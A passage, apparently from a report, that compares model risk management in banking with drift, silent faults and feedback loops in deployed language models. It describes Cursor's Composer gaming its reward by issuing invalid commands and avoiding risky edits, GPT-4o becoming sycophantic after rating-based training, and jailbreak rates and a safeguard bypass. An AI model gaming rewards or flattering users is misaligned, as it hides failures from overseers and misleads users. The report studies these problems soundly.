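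The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with the skill to find a model's faults, the influence to have them fixed and an incentive to look. That incentive is stronger when they are separate from the developers. The agencies warned against relying on a model's users for this analysis, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Wells Fargo had a faulty mortgage tool for five years and had itself concluded that the fault did not harm borrowers, which shows why it matters who assesses an error.

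On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex ones only, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
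| Independent challenge | Stronger the more it is separate from development | Needs enough independence, but rigour matters more than organisation |
| Status | "Supervisory expectations" | No enforceable standards |

Under the new text, banks should still validate models (normally before first use), monitor them, and compare their predictions with outcomes. If a model deteriorates, they should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. The timing of validation depends partly on how often the model changes, but the text sets no schedule. A bank that retrains a model every month, as in Amed and colleagues' tests, has to decide how much of the validation to repeat each time.

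The narrower definition may leave out some faults that have caused harm. If Wells Fargo's mortgage tool worked roughly like the simplified example in the last section, it could count as simple arithmetic or a fixed rule.

The biggest change is in enforcement. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. Under the new text, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for non-compliance, although supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) more narrowly rules out criticism for non-compliance "alone". A validator who wants to delay a profitable model therefore has less outside support, which could weaken the influence validators need for effective challenge.

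The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. SR 26-2 still covers ordinary scorecards and other machine-learning models, but not generative AI, which includes language models, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to set suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance would therefore cover a random forest that a bank used to screen payments, but not a language model used for the same job, as in Tan and colleagues' Coinbase test. In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these systems.

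## Ageing and unnoticed regressions in language models

The drift seen in credit and fraud scores should appear in another learned system only if the same causes are present. One can check this by listing the conditions that produced the drift in scoring and seeing whether each holds under continuous deployment, in which the provider changes a system's weights, instructions or software while people use it. Banks have to make this comparison themselves because the new US guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI.

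Credit scores aged because lenders kept the same weights for years while the economy and lending standards changed, and the problem could take up to two years to show up in defaults. Scoring errors went unnoticed because the wrong scores looked ordinary, average scores barely changed, and borrowers had no correct score to compare with theirs. Language models share some of these conditions. The world may change around a fixed model, as it did with credit scores, but the provider may also change the service and keep its name.

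### A fixed model in a changing world

A language model learns from text collected up to a cut-off date. If a company appoints a new chief executive after that date, the same question about who runs it has a different right answer, which is concept drift.

Search compensates for outdated knowledge by putting newer facts into the model's input, much as a behavioural credit score uses a customer's latest payments while its weights stay fixed. Suppose 10 percent of questions depend on a fact that has changed. If the model searches for 80 percent of those, and 90 percent of the searches find the current answer, search corrects 72 percent of the outdated answers and leaves 2.8 percent of all answers out of date. The decision to search is the weak point, because a model that learned the old answer may have no sign that the answer needs checking. A tester could measure the benefit of search by asking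 questions whose answers changed after the training cut-off, with search on and off.

Search does not help if people start using the model for harder work, which is a form of covariate shift. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes this happening with Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and editing software. A growing share of Codex sessions ran so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. Tests confirmed that performance fell as compactions added up. For example, if sessions without compaction succeed 80 percent of the time and sessions with it succeed 65 percent of the time, raising the share of compacted sessions from 10 to 40 percent lowers the average success rate from 78.5 to 74 percent, even if the model stays the same.

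### One name, several systems

A lender that keeps its scorecard knows that the formula has not changed, but users of a language model often cannot be sure that the model is the same. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it keeps revising its models, so scores for earlier ones may differ slightly from those it first published. The Decoder reports that an update to GPT-5.6 Sol applied in ChatGPT but not in Codex, so two versions then had the same name. Such changes can be improvements. OpenAI reports that the updated model gave 68 percent fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant.

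A provider can also pass a request to a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). A week later, a user who thought it was slower and felt different checked the logs and saw that GPT-5.2 had answered (forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). A likely reason is that OpenAI rerouted requests it suspected of supporting cyberattacks. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it still planned to add notices telling users when this happened.

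The software around a model can greatly affect its performance, even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's results on a set of puzzle games with and without two settings, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that enables compaction. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but the result implies that accidentally turning off such a setting could cause a large regression without any change to the model.

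### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an early attempt to measure provider-side changes. They asked the same questions of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. The two mathematical tasks were to say whether a number is prime and to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits ends at 1.

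| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Although the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 usually skipped it in June, and its average reply to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general, though some news outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. GPT-4 had improved on questions that required combining several facts, while GPT-3.5 had declined.

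The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. They found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so a change in its usual guess had looked like a collapse in ability. They also criticised the coding test, which failed a program if the model had put extra text around it, even if the code was correct.

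Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the table shows the revised results. But they drew these numbers at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and most composites in that range are easy to spot. A solver that labeled even numbers and those ending in 5 as composite, and all others as prime, would get every prime and about 67 percent of the composites right. Its overall score would be 84 percent, the same as GPT-4's in March. GPT-4's score is therefore weak evidence that it could test harder numbers, though the match does not prove that it worked this way.

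The happy-number test is more convincing because guessing is very unlikely to produce 84 percent accuracy when the answer can be anything from 0 to 4. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June. Without that request, its accuracy was 27 percent in March and 32 percent in June. GPT-4 therefore did worse on the step-by-step prompt in June mainly because it no longer reliably followed the instruction to reason.

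Such large swings may not have been typical. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. Chen and colleagues describe the changes it found on common benchmarks as small, mostly below 5 percent.

### Ability and confidence

A recession can spoil a credit score's calibration while barely changing how it ranks borrowers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between a language model's capability, which comes mostly from its expensive initial training, and its behaviour, which cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning can change. The happy-number results fit this distinction, as do the puzzle scores that tripled without a change of model.

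Prompts that stop working are harder to fix than a miscalibrated credit model, though. A lender can often recalibrate the model by adding one constant to every borrower's log-odds, but a developer has to find new prompts, perhaps for every task, without a formula for deriving them.

The confidence a language model states in its answers is a closer parallel to a credit score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence, and 90 are right. If 20 of the facts then change, spread evenly over right and wrong answers, a model that is not updated and cannot search would still state 90 percent confidence, but only 72 of its answers would be right. Lowering its stated confidence to 72 percent would make it match the model's accuracy on average.

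Some facts, such as the name of a minister, may be out of date within a year, while others, such as the boiling point of water, stay the same. If a language model is equally confident about both, its confidence no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and subtracting a constant from every confidence score cannot restore the ranking. Payment pauses on loans in 2020 caused a similar problem in credit models by giving payers and non-payers nearly the same score. A language model would avoid part of the ranking problem by being less confident about facts that tend to change.

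Chen and colleagues recorded the models' answers to the prime-number questions but not their confidence, so the results can't show whether the models still ranked composites apart from primes. In June GPT-4 called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite. It might still have been more confident about the true composites, in which case a different cut-off would have recovered some accuracy, or it might have been unable to tell composites from primes. The parallel with credit therefore has some support for capability and behaviour, but not for stated confidence.

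### Faults that returned plausible answers

On 16 June 2026, about 10 percent of requests to many of Anthropic's Claude models began to fail with errors. Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Faults that make answers worse without causing an error message have lasted much longer. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* together describe six of these. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer's account, describes the OpenAI fault discussed below.

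| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August–4 September 2025 | Worse answers |
| Anthropic misconfigured some servers | 25 August–2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Anthropic's new code exposed a compiler bug | Late August–12 September 2025 | Likeliest next word sometimes dropped |
| OpenAI's Codex removed users' settings | 1 October 2025–9 January 2026 | Some programs much slower |
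| Anthropic lowered the default level of reasoning | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Less thorough work |
| Anthropic's software kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Anthropic told the model to write less | 16–20 April 2026 | 3 percent drop on one test |

None of these faults came from the model ageing. They resemble the errors at Equifax and Wells Fargo, in which software produced wrong but believable results.

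The first fault initially sent 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong server. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

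An ordinary benchmark could easily miss a fault of this size. If the affected requests were 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, average accuracy would fall by 0.08 points when the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, and by 1.6 points at the peak. On a test of 1,000 questions with accuracy around 80 percent, chance alone often moves the result by more than a point. A test that bypassed the faulty routing system would have shown no fall. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

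The compiler bug was harder to trace because it came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking among the most likely, and the bug could remove the most likely word. If that word had a 90 percent chance and two others had 6 and 4 percent, the model would be left with a 60–40 choice between two poor words. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause.

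Users noticed these problems before Anthropic's tests did. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. A software developer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. That criticism best fits the compiler bug, because a test could have checked directly that the most likely word was still there.

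### Six weeks of complaints in 2026

The faults of spring 2026 were in the software around Claude, so they did not affect companies that used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level because some users had complained of long waits and, in its own tests, the lower level gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic explained the change within the product, but users soon said the tool seemed less intelligent, and most kept the new default.

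The second fault came from an attempt to save time and money. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to confirm the cause. It later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

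The third change told Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in most final replies. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed the 3 percent drop.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users described very different symptoms because the changes overlapped and affected different people. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

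### The fault that OpenAI's investigation missed

OpenAI also began an investigation because users complained in autumn 2025 that Codex had got worse, although Tibo's team saw no immediate sign of it in their own use or in the main product statistics. The team had all employees use the same version as customers, made it easier to report bad results and trained models to predict whether users would come back. It found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made replies switch language had affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

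But Codex had another fault. Since 1 October it had been deleting settings that tell programs where to find fast mathematical libraries. The programs still ran, but used slower methods and showed no error. Fitch measured one task at 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24, and reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some work that should have run on graphics chips. Codex's diagnostic tools could not record the deletion because it happened before they started. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. His account is partly an advertisement to employers, but OpenAI's release notes thank him for the investigation.

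### A habit that outlived several models

Some regressions are changes that no test measures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit caused no sudden drop in a test score. It was identified when a safety researcher asked to include the two words in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026). Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

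OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had mistakenly rewarded such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as all the other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, yet GPT-5.5 still showed the habit in early tests, so a fault can persist after a model is replaced if the next model's training passes it on.

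### How language models differ from credit scores

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted, but nobody records one agreed outcome for a chatbot's answer, so regressions are harder to prove. Anthropic's lower reasoning level gave faster but slightly worse work, and there was no equivalent of a default rate to show whether the trade-off was worthwhile. However, some answers can be checked much sooner than a loan can. A programmer can run code within minutes, which may help explain why so many of the known complaints concern programming tools.

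Faults in language models are also harder to notice because the models have so many uses. A credit score predicts much the same event for every applicant, whereas people use one language model to write software, summarise contracts and plan meals. A fault can ruin one of these uses and barely change the model's average performance. Fitch's fault affected only people with certain software setups, and Anthropic's reasoning bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

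Replacing models often reduces ageing but creates more chances for new faults. Mortgage lenders have used Classic FICO for more than twenty years, whereas Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. A model replaced that quickly has little time to become outdated, especially if it can search. But each release brings new weights, instructions and software, and the length limits that harmed Claude Code arrived with Opus 4.7. Frequent replacement also leaves little time to learn what normal performance looks like. Customers who build products on a model face a related problem. In 2023, OpenAI kept each fixed version available for only a few months, then required customers to move to a newer one.

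Faults in language models are much easier to detect early because users can read the output. Anyone can see Thai characters in an English reply, whereas a borrower could not tell that Equifax had calculated a score from the wrong date. The language-model faults in the table lasted between four days and about 14 weeks, compared with eight years for Wells Fargo's mortgage tool. This comparison somewhat favours language models, because the services are too new to have had a known eight-year fault.

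Complaints also produce false alarms. When people said in 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, many sceptics thought these users had simply used it long enough to notice its limits. Users are likely to notice forgetfulness or a change of language much sooner than a wrong date or an outdated fact, which looks the same as a correct one. If another program uses the output directly, there may be nobody reading it who could notice a fault.

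## User feedback and attackers in continuously updated AI systems

User complaints exposed several of the faults described in the last section. Some providers also retrain their models on users' reactions, so a model's answers shape the data its successor learns from. This is the main condition for a feedback loop, and it also holds for a lender that retrains on its own loans.

### From a heart to a training signal

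*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot in three steps, using the heart reactions that users can add to its replies.

1. Meta recorded a 1 for each reply that received a heart and a 0 for each reply that did not. Only about 0.1 percent received one.
2. It took a million of these examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a smaller model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart.
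3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the smaller model scored them, and training made replies like the best one more likely. Separate models, trained on paid annotators' judgements, rewarded helpfulness and safety on other prompts.

A user may have liked a reply marked 0, just as an undisputed card payment can be fraudulent. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them at the end of a conversation. Someone who got a correct answer about a tax form may have left without giving one.

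As a predictor of hearts, the smaller model worked very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. Meta then compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | | 0.72% |
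| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The third version gained 280 hearts per million replies, but its average helpfulness score was clearly lower. It sometimes said goodbye for no reason, because replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart. If that ratio still held in the test, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 7 percent of the extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which is harder to call a fault, so removing the goodbyes would leave most of the change in place.

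Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so earning hearts may not itself make users stay.

This is direct evidence that training on reactions can make a model less helpful in annotators' judgment. It does not yet show a loop, because Meta trained on hearts that users had given to earlier versions. In a second round, the hearts would come from people talking to the more cheerful chatbot. Under the theory of performative prediction, the change could either settle or keep growing, and Han and colleagues did not measure which would happen.

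Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, have trained on clicks and views for much longer. This can create a feedback loop, because people can click only on what the system shows them. If users like two videos equally but the system shows one nine times as often, that video will collect nine times as many clicks, and a model that counts clicks without allowing for exposure will favour it again. Han and colleagues cite recommender systems as their inspiration and as precedents for learning from behaviour, but they do not measure whether repeated retraining narrows what people see. The precedent therefore supports the loop only by analogy. A direct test would randomly assign some users to a recommender that retrains on their clicks and others to one that stays fixed, then compare what the two groups see after many rounds.

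### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory worked, and included newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

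Giving user ratings more weight can make training favour flattery, even if neither the ratings nor the main reward signal changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30 percent of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

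OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Measured approval more than benefit |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the release | Mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

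The user trial was a weak check on this change because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If users rate flattering responses higher in the training data, they will usually do so in the trial too. Lenders make a similar mistake when they test a scorecard only on applicants an earlier scorecard accepted.

The expert testers had noticed a change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The testers had the skill but lacked the influence needed for "effective challenge" under the old US guidance for banks.

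OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas Wells Fargo took five years to correct its mortgage tool after the first warning. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many of them.

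It is less certain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part", and it gives no results for the same update without the ratings. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the reversal, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. That comparison cannot establish the cause, because OpenAI had changed the instructions on Sunday to reduce the flattery, so they would have differed whatever the original cause.

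The episode is direct evidence that a model can please users in a trial while breaking its developer's own rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that those rules include a section against sycophancy. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let doubts about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Because OpenAI withdrew the update so soon, the episode does not show what would have happened if the next model had been trained on ratings of the sycophantic one.

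### Code models that retrain within hours

Accepting or rejecting a suggested piece of code is a more specific signal than a heart. In 2022, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had a filter that worked much like a credit score, using a logistic regression with 11 inputs that was apparently built to predict whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. If the score fell below 15 percent, Copilot showed no suggestion.

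Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the rival code editor Cursor instead trained the model that writes the suggestions. The model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, then

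expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, while one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Training therefore pushes Tab to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. At the time of that account, releasing a new version and collecting programmers' reactions to it took 1.5 to 2 hours.

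The new Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer rejected suggestions. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would again accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

Cursor doesn't learn whether a user would have accepted a suggestion it withheld, just as a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The training method reduces this problem because it needs some randomness in the model's behaviour, so Tab still shows some suggestions it would usually withhold. A lender can get similar information by lending to random applicants, but an unpaid loan can cost thousands of dollars, while an unwanted suggestion only distracts the user for a moment. Selective labels should therefore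 do less lasting harm in Tab than in credit.

Acceptance also does not measure code quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system, built for an open-source editor plug-in, that counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if they make other edits or do not press Tab within 10 seconds. The system therefore records a rejection when a programmer reads a suggestion carefully for 11 seconds before accepting it, and a success when a programmer hastily accepts code with a bug.

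In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a second Cursor model in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands, and Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Its rewards use evidence that takes longer to arrive than a key press, but usually arrives within an hour. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that programmers kept in their code rose by 2.28 percent and the number of dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

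Two faults appeared. The first was that Cursor's software originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. If a success has a reward of 1 and a failure has a reward of −1, a task with a 30 percent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid command. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

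The second fault was that Composer could be penalised for bad code but not for code it never wrote, so training favoured asking the user a clarifying question over making a risky edit. The share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

These faults are the clearest direct evidence of a feedback loop in a deployed language model. In both cases, the model's behaviour determined which failures were counted against it, and later versions were trained on the resulting data. A lender would have the same problem if its records left out every loan that went badly wrong.

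Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work is not done. That is true only if users' dissatisfaction reaches the training data. Users did encounter the broken commands, but Cursor's software discarded those examples. Frequent releases make such gaps more dangerous. At one release every five hours, a fault that took as long to reverse as GPT-4o's sycophancy could persist through 24 versions. The accounts of both faults come from Cursor, which sells the products, and do not include how long either fault lasted.

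Reinforcement learning alone does not create this loop. GitHub's *The road to better completions* also describes using rewards to train a model to make useful suggestions, but a reward can come from automatic tests of the code, which stay the same when users change.

### Training on generated text

A model can also affect its successors through the text it writes. People publish that text online, and developers collect it when they gather training data for the next model.

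Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested an extreme version of this loop. They trained a small language model on a standard set of text, used it to write a new set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on the original text. The first model's perplexity was 34, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 34 equally likely words. Models trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse.

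When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, in which every fact is on average as common as in the model's own training data. The first set has a 37 percent chance of omitting the fact. After five generations, the fact has about a 73 percent chance of having disappeared, and later models can't recover it once it has.

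The experiment replaced human text with generated text, but developers can keep both. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when generated data accumulated alongside the original data.

Other theoretical work seems much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether errors grow without limit over the generations. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could stop improving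 as its training data grows, and so fail the second test, without ever getting worse from one generation to the next.

Evidence at larger scale is mostly reassuring but covers few rounds of training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic data need not harm a large model, and that the right mixture with natural text can help substantially. Textbook-style synthetic data did show some of the patterns of collapse. One round cannot reveal damage that builds up over several, but the paper also notes a wide gap between forecasts of collapse and actual progress of models trained on synthetic data.

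Developers can also check generated data before they use it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a strong model supplies verified answers, the verified data accumulates, and each new version is trained from the same base model rather than from the previous version. Restarting from the base model prevents errors in one version's weights from passing directly to the next, but an error that the verifier misses would stay in the data for every later version.

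Small experiments that discard real data provide direct evidence of model collapse, but this evidence applies only by analogy to deployed models that keep real data. In practice, a milder effect seems more likely, in which one model's quirks pass to the next, as happened with the OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins.

### Attackers who can keep trying

Fraud models face people who want to defeat them, and so do language models. Most providers try to stop their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. An attack that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. The conditions that made card fraud so adaptive are present to different degrees:

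| Condition | Card fraud | Misuse of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap repeated attempts | Yes, until the bank blocks the card | Yes, until the provider closes the account |
| Quick feedback to the attacker | The payment succeeds or fails | The model answers or refuses |
| Financial motive | Nearly always | Common in hacking, less so in weapons |
| Defender can update | Yes | Yes for hosted models, no for published weights |

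An attacker who can try many times may be likely to break a safeguard that rarely fails on a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have a 51 percent chance of at least one success against the first model and a 95 percent chance against the second. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may fail every time and a provider may notice an attacker repeating them.

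Expert attackers now need much longer to jailbreak AI models than they did. In tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological misuse on one model, and more than 7 hours on a model released six months later. But they found such a jailbreak in every system they tested, and other kinds of misuse were often much easier. In 2026 the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The six-hour and 7-hour results don't show a trend, because the requests were of different kinds.

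Defences also vary widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a given field. Across all the fields, the cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. These estimates are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, so a skilled one might pay much less.

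FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try others until one complies. Card thieves did something similar when they took copied cards to countries that didn't use chips. But the leaderboard measures the models' defences, not what real attackers do, so the evidence that attackers switch models rests on the analogy with card fraud. Old methods can also keep working on newer models. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

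### How long a safeguard lasts

Hours of expert effort measure how hard a safeguard is to break, not how long it lasts in use. The best-documented case of how long one lasted is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller model that blocks suspicious requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

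Somebody found a way past the safeguard within three days, and the repair took less than three weeks. Anthropic describes the bypass as minor because every weaker model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic's 99 percent figure applies only to the known technique. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter did similarly well against disguises its designers had anticipated.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests it blocks may be harmless, as with card-fraud alerts. A bank can ask the cardholder about an alert, but an AI provider may never find out what a blocked user intended.

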